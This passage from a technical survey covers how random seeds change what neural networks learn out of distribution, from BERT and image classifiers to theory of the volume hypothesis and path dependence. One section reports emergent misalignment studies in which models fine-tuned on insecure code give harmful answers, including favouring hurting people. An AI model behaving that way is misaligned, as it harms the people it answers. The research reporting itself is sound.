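A convexity gap is measured between two networks, so an experimenter would need at least a few finished networks from each cluster to place a new run. An early checkpoint can also be informative only if the runs have already begun to separate. In question formation, they had not begun to separate when the training loss levelled off. On the parentheses task, networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the ID strings. RoBERTa's fine-tuning runs formed no clear clusters, so for that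 model there would be no cluster to predict.

### A case for causal features

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion. It reports that features with a causal role in a model's answers predict the model's behavior under a change of distribution better than features without one. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights that is now well behind the strongest models but far larger than any of the transformers above.

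The researchers wanted to predict whether a model's answer to a given input is correct. In one task, the model must say whether an item's cost lies between two prices. They started from a known description of the steps, in which the model compares the cost with each price and then combines the results. They then searched the model's internal activations for the part that holds an intermediate result, such as the outcome of one comparison. To test a candidate, they copied its value from the model's run on one input into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed as it should under that description.

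In counterfactual simulation, they copy the same part of a new input's activations into the model's runs on several inputs that it is known to handle correctly. If the resulting answers match those that the new input's intermediate result should produce, they predict that the model's answer to the new input is correct. The main alternatives are the model's own confidence and a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize correct answers from activations at the last word-part of the prompt. The table gives AUROC, now for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

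| Method | Prices, familiar format | Prices, other currency format | Names, familiar | Names, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last position | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "names" task is to choose which of two people a sentence should mention next. The probe was the best method on familiar prices, but it did only about as well as confidence scores when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten such changes across five tasks, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was small on tasks such as MMLU, where researchers know little about how the model solves them. Implementation details also affected the result, and a version that compared only the first few words of the output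 scored 0.62 on the changed currency format.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns a correlation across inputs and the other a correlation across networks. Huang and colleagues follow one model from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. A feature that accompanies correct answers without helping to produce them can easily lose its link to correctness when the inputs change. Li and colleagues compare networks, measuring attention only on familiar inputs. Their correlation can hold across networks even if the heads do nothing useful, as long as training tends to produce nesting and these heads together. It should weaken when the training conditions change, and the AUROC did fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on unseen combinations of settings.

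Counterfactual simulation needs the new input itself, although not its correct answer. It can indicate that a particular answer is unreliable, but it can't predict which rule a network will follow on a whole class of inputs. It also needs a description of the right way to solve the task. For an underspecified task with several candidate rules, a researcher would have to carry out the search for each one.

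### What a useful signal needs

Almost all of these signals depend on a population of networks whose OOD behaviour is already known. Using the attention statistics to make predictions required training on 150 such networks, and the loss-surface method needs reference networks from each cluster. The hierarchical head is a partial exception because the researchers derived it from their understanding of nesting, but they still needed the 270 networks to find out that it works. The ablations also showed that, for the most common type of head, the obvious reason for expecting it to work was wrong.

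To record how a population of networks behaves on unfamiliar inputs, an experimenter needs a test made of such inputs, and running that test on a new network is easier than analysing its attention. An internal signal is most useful in practice when no such test exists, but then there are no known outcomes to learn from. The signal would therefore have to carry over from tasks where the rules are known to tasks where they aren't.

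Li and colleagues did not show this kind of transfer. For question formation, they defined a new type of head and fitted a new predictor to the new population, although the same five attention statistics also worked there (AUROC 0.72). A test of transfer would fix the signal on one task and apply it unchanged to another.

Few organisations can train a large model many times from scratch, so the nearest available population is a set of fine-tuned copies. Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less in larger models, and interpretable patterns to be harder to find when nobody knows the candidate rules. The meaning of a pattern can also change with the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers studied a model on chat-style text and found a feature linked to refusing requests, but the feature failed to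 carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

The same paper gives the example of a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "man" behave identically on such data. Attention to the first auxiliary and attention to the main verb's auxiliary can't be told apart on ID questions for the same reason. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations should lead to predictions that could turn out to be false. This is a reasonable standard for signals of generalization too, and the signals of Li and colleagues meet it on two artificial tasks. Nobody has yet shown that a similar signal predicts which of several rules a large model trained once will follow.

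## Does the variation appear in other domains and in recent large models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT or from small transformers on artificial tasks, so the effect of the seed could be specific to those settings. D'Amour and colleagues tested for it in several other fields. They retrained networks with new seeds, checked that all of them did about equally well on in-distribution data, and then compared them on a different kind of input.

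### Photographs, medical images and hospital records

For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one set of pretrained weights. The OOD tests were ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet's test pictures with several levels of artificial damage. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy in per cent, using the highest damage level for ImageNet-C.

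| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9 ± 0.11 | 86.2 ± 0.09 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on undamaged ones. ImageNet has 50,000 test pictures, so independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points on the pixelated set. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so nearly all of it reflects real differences between the copies. A copy's accuracy on undamaged pictures was not clearly linked to its accuracy on damaged ones. The BiT results isolate the effect of the seed slightly less well, because the copies also used three different methods to set the new output layer's initial weights.

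D'Amour and colleagues also studied a network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. The data covered 703,782 patients in the United States. Every six hours, the network estimates the risk that a patient will develop the condition within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of routine tests, and often at other times when a patient needs closer watching. The time of a test therefore partly reflects the hospital's routines, which may differ elsewhere.

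To test how much the networks relied on this, the researchers shifted each patient's records by a fixed number of hours. In a second version, they also deleted all blood tests except a basic set of seven that includes creatinine. They trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network. On the original test records, the networks scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure of how well they identify patients who develop the condition. On the altered records, the scores were lower and more spread out.

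Some of this spread comes from the kind of network. But two networks of the same kind that differed only in their seed also reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were about different patients or times from those that changed in the other. A hospital that studied one would learn little about how the other responds to a change of routine.

The evidence from medical images is weaker, because each task had only ten networks and the unfamiliar groups were small. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary test images. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Networks that classify skin conditions also varied more within some skin types than overall. But D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types, and only one gave a result unlikely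 to occur by chance (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### New seeds for pretraining

The 100 copies of BERT shared their pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues conjectured that repeating the pretraining would make them differ more. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining the large version of BERT five times and fine-tuning each pretrained model on MNLI 20 times. All 100 of the resulting networks scored between 83.4 and 84.4% on MNLI's ordinary test.

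For HANS and a dozen other diagnostic sets, they report the statistic F, which compares the differences between the five pretraining groups with the differences inside them. F is about 1 if the pretraining seed makes no difference. With 20 runs in each group, the pretraining seed's share of the total variance is roughly

(F − 1) / (F − 1 + 20).

On HANS, F was 4.95, which means the pretraining seed accounts for about 16% of the variation. On a set with spelling errors, F was 25.1, which gives about 55%. Five pretraining runs are too few for precise shares, but the conjecture appears to be right. The fine-tuning seed still accounts for most of the variation on HANS.

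Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) used more pretraining seeds in *The MultiBERTs*, pretraining the smaller version of BERT 25 times and fine-tuning each pretrained model five times per task. The table shows the percentage of the time that two networks gave the same answer.

| Test | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS pairs where the heuristics mislead | 88.3 | 81.9 |

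Accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs could vary by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. Changing that seed raised disagreement from 6.4 to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7 to 18.1% on HANS. Sellam and colleagues emphasize that agreement fell more on HANS, which is true in percentage points, but disagreement rose by about half on both tests. A new pretraining seed therefore seems to increase disagreement by the same proportion whether or not the inputs are familiar.

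The researchers also used the 25 networks to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was steady at 62.6 ± 1.2%. To measure gender bias, they checked how closely the networks' links between occupations and pronoun gender followed US employment statistics. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The averages for the 25 seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 when the researchers grouped the runs at random. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining, partly because they kept BERT's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top.

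A range this wide can hide the effect of a remedy. When Sellam and colleagues continued pretraining on text with some of the gendered pronouns swapped, the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. They could detect this drop reliably because they compared each network with its own altered version. Someone who compared one ordinary network with another pretrained separately on the new text could easily have wrongly concluded that the remedy made the bias worse.

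*PolyPythias* extends this approach to models that generate text, with ten pretraining runs at each of the five Pythia sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The only exceptions were two of the ten largest models, and the training loss of both had spiked. Individual answers were much less consistent. The agreement between runs is given as Cohen's κ,

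κ = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where *a* is the share of questions on which two runs agree and *e* is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If a test has four options and the runs use them equally often, *e* is 0.25, and two runs give the same answer to only about 62% of the questions.

Models this small often guess, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The tests also weren't designed to separate a heuristic from the intended rule, so their scores can look stable even if runs differ in a particular skill, as Baherwani and colleagues found for repeated digits.

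### Equal scores and different answers

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, examined both kinds of stability in RoBERTa-large (about 350 million weights) and the more recent Llama-3.2-3B (about 3.2 billion). They fine-tuned the models with ten seeds per task and measured the consistency of each pair of runs, which is the share of test items on which the two give the same answer.

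The table shows some of the tasks, each with two possible answers. Scores are mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent, and consistency is averaged over all 45 pairs of runs.

| Task | RoBERTa score | RoBERTa consistency | Llama score | Llama consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 ± 0.06 | 95.6 | 89.4 ± 0.09 | 96.6 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.1 ± 7.4 | 86.8 | 72.5 ± 1.6 | 81.1 |
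| WiC (word meanings) | 68.6 ± 2.8 | 80.4 | 68.7 ± 1.6 | 85.9 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 76.5 ± 13.3 | 74.6 | 80.1 ± 0.6 | 86.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.0 ± 16.8 | 64.9 | 84.2 ± 5.2 | 86.8 |

On MultiRC, the Llama runs had almost the same accuracy, but two of them disagreed on about 13% of the questions. Anyone who relies on individual answers would notice this difference, which the average scores don't show.

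RoBERTa's very large standard deviations, such as 16.8 points on COPA, probably mean that some runs barely learned the task. Those runs weren't equally accurate on ID data, so their spread isn't evidence about how equally accurate networks generalize.

Bui and colleagues also report how often two runs are both right. With two possible answers, exactly one run is right whenever they disagree, so

both right = mean accuracy − (1 − consistency) / 2.

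The measure therefore gives no information beyond accuracy and consistency on these tasks. For RoBERTa on the SuperGLUE version of the RTE task, the formula gives 57.9%, but the paper reports 64.6%, so at least one of the published figures for that task must be wrong. Bui and colleagues use this task as one of their examples of RoBERTa's instability.

The Llama experiment had no out-of-distribution test. Its runs disagreed on familiar items, but this doesn't show that they learned different rules, because equally good runs can disagree on such items when their errors are scattered, as in Jordan's image experiments.

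### Robustness that a program can prove

Some classifiers change their answer when someone alters a picture very slightly. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that this can't happen for a given input **x**, meaning that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

A classifier's certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which the proof succeeds. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They stopped each run when its test accuracy reached 99.4% for digits or 84% for frost, so the runs were closely matched on ID data. They ran the verifier on 100 test inputs for each classifier.

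Le and Cao also split the 100 inputs in half and checked whether classifiers that did well on one half did well on the other. The table gives certified robustness, in per cent, for some of the values of ε they tried.

| Data | ε | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
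| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The digit classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their robustness varied greatly. The seeds that did well continued to do well, unlike those in Jordan's test of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

On the Mars images, lucky seeds carried over at some values of ε and barely at others. Le and Cao conclude that one can't count on a seed's robustness to generalize. However, the test was also small. At ε = 0.0006, independent results on 100 inputs could by themselves produce a standard deviation of up to

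√(0.621 × 0.379 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points,

and the observed figure was 5.9. If the classifiers really differ so little, a comparison between two halves of 50 inputs will mostly measure luck. With only ten classifiers, a correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. Both halves come from the same source, so even the digit result doesn't show that a lucky seed would stay lucky on a different kind of picture.

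Two details of the method may add to the spread. Runs that stop at a fixed accuracy can differ in how long they trained, and longer training may change robustness. The verifier also timed out after five minutes per input, so a failed proof doesn't mean a harmful change exists. Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the gains of 2 to 10 points claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The criticism is fair, but their own classifiers had ordinary training, and methods that train for robustness might vary less.

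### Misconduct after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves badly across a broad range of tasks. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some in favour of hurting people. The fine-tuning data contained only code, so questions about other subjects are an out-of-distribution test.

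Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples. Each version then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for good conduct. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version for the five open models with a statistically significant difference on at least one of two seeds.

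| Model | Weights (billions) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The difference was significant on both seeds for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but only on seed 200 for the other three models. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent in two models and inconsistent in three. This classification exaggerates the difference between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 on seed 100, which doesn't count as an effect, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02, which does. All ten differences in the table are in the same direction, so the seed seems to change the size of the effect more than its direction.

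Seed 200 also gave the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds' effects were unrelated across models, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only about one time in 16. This happened possibly because the same seed put the training examples in the same order for every model. But the paper describes training each model on both kinds of code and evaluating it with two random seeds, which could also mean that only the sampling of answers changed.

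The timing of the effect varied too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. They sensibly recommend stopping early, but a stopping point that is safe in one run may be too late in another.

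Two seeds can't show how often misalignment occurs. Every run also had the same amount of training, which doesn't guarantee equal skill at the coding task. A better test would compare many runs that are equally good at the task and check whether only some are misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varying the learning rate schedule for one fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that runs with equal loss don't easily split into aligned and misaligned groups, although the runs differed in schedule and not just in seed.

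Small changes to the experiment can also look like an effect of the seed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the thresholds. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions they selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they chose beforehand. Comparing rates across papers therefore can't show how much the seed matters.

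Domingues and colleagues also found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two runs with the same misalignment score might differ in the kind of harm they do, just as the Llama runs gave different answers on MultiRC despite nearly equal accuracy.

### Does scale shrink the variation?

Some comparisons suggest that larger models vary less. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet pictures and 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% and 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. Llama-3.2-3B had a smaller standard deviation than RoBERTa-large on ten of Bui and colleagues' twelve tasks. The larger of the two Qwen2.5 models succeeded consistently where the smaller one succeeded in only some runs. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters where BERT did.

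Larger models did not always vary less. BiT varied more than ResNet-50 on ObjectNet and on pictures with altered contrast (see the table above). The Llama runs were more consistent with each other than the RoBERTa runs on eight tasks but less consistent on four. BERT-large was much less stable than BERT-base on the paraphrase task MRPC, and the only outliers in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size.

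Most of these comparisons vary more than model size. The BiT copies shared pretrained weights, while each ResNet-50 started from scratch. Bui and colleagues updated all of RoBERTa's weights but trained Llama with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 2.3 million here. They suggest that LoRA, rather than model size, may explain why Llama's scores were steadier.

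In the misalignment experiment, the two models with a significant effect on both seeds had over 200 billion weights. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is as large as the larger of them and had a significant effect on only one seed. This could be like the result for small transformers on question formation, where the seed mattered most when the data pushed training towards both rules. A larger model may be further from the point where training could go either way.

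Of these studies, only *PolyPythias* repeats the whole pretraining for language models of different sizes, and it stops at 410 million weights because of the cost. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 runs of BERT, a small model by current standards, took 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's specialized chips. *PolyPythias* mentions one set of runs with a larger model, in which Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights ten times, but they have not released the trained networks.

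The cost of pretraining grows roughly with the number of weights times the length of the text. Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion word-parts. The model with 405 billion weights that Jurafsky and Martin describe had over 15 trillion, so one run of it takes about

(405 / 7) × (15,000 / 210) ≈ 4,100

times as much computation as one of the ten Llama-2 runs. Experimenters who want to vary the seed in models of that size can usually afford to repeat only the fine-tuning.

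## Could theory predict the distribution over mechanisms?

A theory that predicted how often networks learn each rule would remove the need to train many runs. One can calculate these frequencies exactly for very small networks, but for larger ones there are two competing explanations of what determines them.

### Counting, interpolating and deriving

The simplest of three levels of prediction is counting, which means training many runs and assuming that new ones will split the same way. If 12 of 100 runs follow a rule, the true share is uncertain by several percentage points. The next 100 runs will also vary by chance, so anywhere from about 3 to 21 of them could follow the rule. The estimate seems to hold only for the exact set-up that produced it, since two experiments with BERT found very different average scores on HANS.

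Interpolation uses counts at several settings to predict the split between mechanisms at a setting in between, such as a new mixture of training sentences or a new model size. It assumes that nothing unexpected happens between the measured settings. This can fail at the edge of the range. In question formation, runs consistently followed the linear rule when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching, but runs at 100% followed neither rule.

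Deriving the frequencies means calculating the distribution of outcomes from the distribution of initial weights, the training data and the training procedure, before anyone trains a network.

### An exact solution for two weights

Take a network with two inputs and two weights,

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and training data in which both inputs always equal the right answer, x₁ = x₂ = y. The network can fit the data by copying x₁, by copying x₂, or by any mixture in which the weights add up to 1. With squared error, the loss on one example is

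½y²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Its slope is y²(w₁ + w₂ − 1) with respect to both weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at *a* and *b*, their difference remains a − b throughout training, while their sum moves to 1 (unless the steps are too large). The final weights must be

w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2.

A run that starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.3 ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. A run with the starting values swapped ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both fit the training data perfectly. On unfamiliar data with x₂ = −x₁, the output is (a − b)x₁, so the first run gives 0.8x₁ and the second gives −0.8x₁.

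Now suppose each seed gives independent draws of *a* and *b* from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². Their difference has variance 2s², so w₁ is normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance s²/2. This predicts the distribution of w₁ across seeds exactly, but predicting a single run requires knowing its initial weights.

The solution also shows that the order of the examples has no effect, because every example pushes both weights equally. Training for longer changes nothing once the weights add up to 1. Weight decay, however, would shrink the difference between the weights at every step, so all runs would end with nearly equal weights and the seed would no longer affect the outcome.

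Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give a more general formula. If the loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix *H*, and the initial weights have independent normal distributions with variance 1, the covariance of the weights after training time *t* is

e^(−Ht) · (e^(−Ht))ᵀ.

The spread of the runs shrinks quickly in directions where the bowl is steep and not at all where it is flat. In the two-weight network, the difference between the weights is a flat direction, so the initial spread along it does not shrink.

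### How outcomes can cluster

The weights in this example form one bell curve, whereas steady runs on question formation ended at either 0 or 100%. Scoring could explain part of this difference. Suppose the two-weight network classifies inputs by the sign of its output, and x₁ gives the right sign on unfamiliar data. Every run with *a* greater than *b* then scores 100% and every other run scores 0%, so the scores form two groups even though the weights form one. However, Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in the loss, which has no such cut-off, so scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

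Weights can cluster too, and a small change to the network is enough to make this happen. Replace each weight with the square of a trainable number:

f(x₁, x₂) = u₁²x₁ + u₂²x₂.

On the same training data, each step now multiplies u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. The point (u₁, u₂) moves along a straight line through the origin until it reaches the circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, where training stops. If the initial values are normal with equal variance, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The final weight on x₁ is cos²θ, where θ is the angle of the line.

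This weight is above 0.9 in about 20% of runs and below 0.1 in another 20%, but between 0.45 and 0.55 in only 6%. The runs cluster near the two extremes, where the network relies almost entirely on one input. The straight line between the extremes crosses a barrier but the circle does not, which resembles what Juneja and colleagues found for the BERT copies. So outcomes can cluster even when all the solutions lie on one connected curve.

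Both examples have exact solutions because training leaves a quantity unchanged, either the difference between the weights or the ratio of u₁ to u₂. Nobody has found a similar unchanging quantity that determines which rule a transformer learns. The order of the training data does not matter in either example, but Li and colleagues found that it mattered about as much as the initial weights. A small change to the initial values also stays small in both examples, whereas a tiny change to one weight led to a different network in the image classifier that Summers and Dinneen trained.

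### The volume account

One theory, the volume hypothesis, holds that training picks more or less at random among the weight settings that fit the data. The chance of learning a rule is then the share of those settings that implement it. These shares could be very unequal. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) notes that a minimum twice as flat in every direction has 2ᴺ times the volume, where *N* is the number of weights. Researchers developed the hypothesis to explain why networks do well on new examples at all, so applying it to the choice between two rules that both fit the training data extends it beyond its original purpose.

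The volume account is exactly right for both solved examples. If we draw the initial values at random and keep only the draws that already fit the data, the distribution of outcomes is the same as after gradient descent. Larger networks need not behave this way. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences on the odds. If *A* and *B* are two regions of weight space with low training loss, then

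log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)].

Here P(A) is the chance that a run ends in *A*, V(A) is the chance that random initial weights already lie in *A*, and D(A) is the average factor by which training raises the density of runs there. In the strong version of the hypothesis, the density term is zero whenever the two regions have the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. A weaker version, which they find more reasonable, requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term.

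Using the formula to predict a split would require very high precision. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like one small language model, with 31 million weights, is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. A split of 60 to 40 corresponds to a difference of only 0.18 between two such exponents, so predicting it would require knowing each exponent to about one part in two billion. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. The networks that implement a rule take up more space than the surroundings of a single network, but the exponents would probably still be huge. If the volumes of two rules typically differ by even a few orders of magnitude, nearly every run should learn the same rule, so an even split would require a coincidence or a large density term.

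### Testing the volume account

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with a prediction made without gradient descent. They trained a network a million times to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 pictures, and recorded each run's answers to the same 100 test pictures. They counted two runs as the same function if all 100 answers matched, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. To make the prediction, they drew a million functions from a mathematical approximation of very wide random networks, restricted to those that fit the training data.

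The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's frequency usually agreed between the methods to within a factor of ten. In a similar experiment with another optimizer, the agreement held even after the networks had trained for 64 more epochs with no training errors.

This is impressive for a calculation that involves no training, but it doesn't show that theory can predict which rules networks learn. The test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the functions differ only in their mistakes on familiar kinds of input. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different pictures were nearly independent, as Jordan later did for CIFAR-10. Two methods can therefore agree just because the same pictures are difficult for both. Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also too coarse to predict how runs split between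 rules. If theory predicted a 60% share and the odds were off by that much, the true share could be as low as 13% or as high as 94%.

Later experiments found larger differences between random sampling and training. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) drew random weights until a network fitted the whole training set, a method called guess and check. The resulting networks generalized worse than trained ones. Guess and check becomes too slow as the training set grows, so those experiments used at most 32 examples. Earlier experiments with more data had supported the volume hypothesis.

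Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of data explains the conflict. They used small image classifiers in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so one can in principle count the weight settings that give each combination of training and test accuracy. There are far too many settings to check individually, so they used an algorithm that moves through them by flipping a few weights at a time. The algorithm penalizes moves to combinations it has already visited often, making it less likely to accept them. Once it visits all the combinations about equally often, the size of each one's penalty shows how many settings produce it. The slowest case took 645 hours.

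The table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data with the accuracy after full gradient descent, for one network on handwritten digits. Figures are in per cent.

| Training pictures | Random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank with more data across three architectures and two datasets, but for a deeper network on the same digits, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data accumulate. However, a gap of 13.5 points is still large, and the experiment measured only in-distribution accuracy.

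Adding examples on which both rules agree doesn't help to separate them, so a large but ambiguous training set can contain almost no evidence about the rule. It is unclear which of the two regimes applies. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorization, a simplified model of a deep network, when the network is wide compared with its depth.

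### Path dependence

The rival account is that chance events early in training commit a run to one rule. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on which circuits form first. Early circuits survive and make alternatives unnecessary, so the network halfway through training is a good guide to the final one. If path dependence is low, training replaces early circuits with better ones, and all runs end up much the same. Hebbar and Hubinger don't take a position on which is closer to the truth.

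In the replies, one reader offered to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training results are easy to replicate. Another reader responded with an experiment in which a small network trained for about 100 steps with a penalty on large weights and then continued without it. Its boundary between the two categories differed from that of a network trained with no penalty at all, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

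The two readers then found that they disagreed mostly about the definition of path dependence. Almost all random seeds could lead to the same outcome even if a small deliberate change early in training would lead to a different one. The first reader wouldn't call this path dependence, since the path makes no difference to ordinary runs. The first reader's definition is the relevant one for differences between seeds. The penalty example shows that an experimenter can steer a run, but it isn't evidence that chance does.

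### What each account predicts

The two accounts make different predictions about the initial weights, the order of the examples and longer training.

| Change | Volume account | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| New initial weights | The outcome may change, but the odds follow from volume | The outcome may change because different circuits form first |
| New order of the same examples | The odds stay the same, even if the order is deliberate | Early examples count for more, so a deliberate order can change the odds |
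| Longer training | The odds stay the same or shift towards the larger region | Each run keeps the rule it learned early |

Li and colleagues found that initial weights and data order have similar effects on single runs, which fits both accounts. They used random data orders, so their experiment doesn't show whether a deliberately chosen order would change the odds of each mechanism. Two other results favour path dependence. Image classifiers that shared the first 3% of training ended up with no barrier between them, whereas those that split at the start had one. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed largely determined how well a network generalized after fine-tuning, except in borderline cases.

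The evidence on longer training is mixed. QQP networks near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training continued, as path dependence predicts. But every run on the original question-formation data followed the linear rule when the training loss levelled off, and many later stopped following it. Settling on a rule early in training can't explain this change, although the runs might already have differed internally in ways that their answers didn't show.

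The same experiment is a problem for the strong volume account. If training kept sampling freely from all the weights that fit the data, one long run would visit both rules, spending time on each in proportion to its volume. Some runs did swing between the rules, but the steady ones stayed at 0 or 100%. The volume account can still hold in a weaker form, which compares the volumes of whole basins and assumes that each run falls into one basin and stays there. Early chance can then determine which basin a run falls into, while volume sets the odds across many runs, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

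Hebbar and Hubinger also ask whether consistency over time and consistency between runs are opposites, as a single scale from low to high path dependence would imply. Results on question formation suggest they aren't, because the runs ended up very different from one another and their answers halfway through training poorly predicted their final rule.

### What a selection theorem can prove

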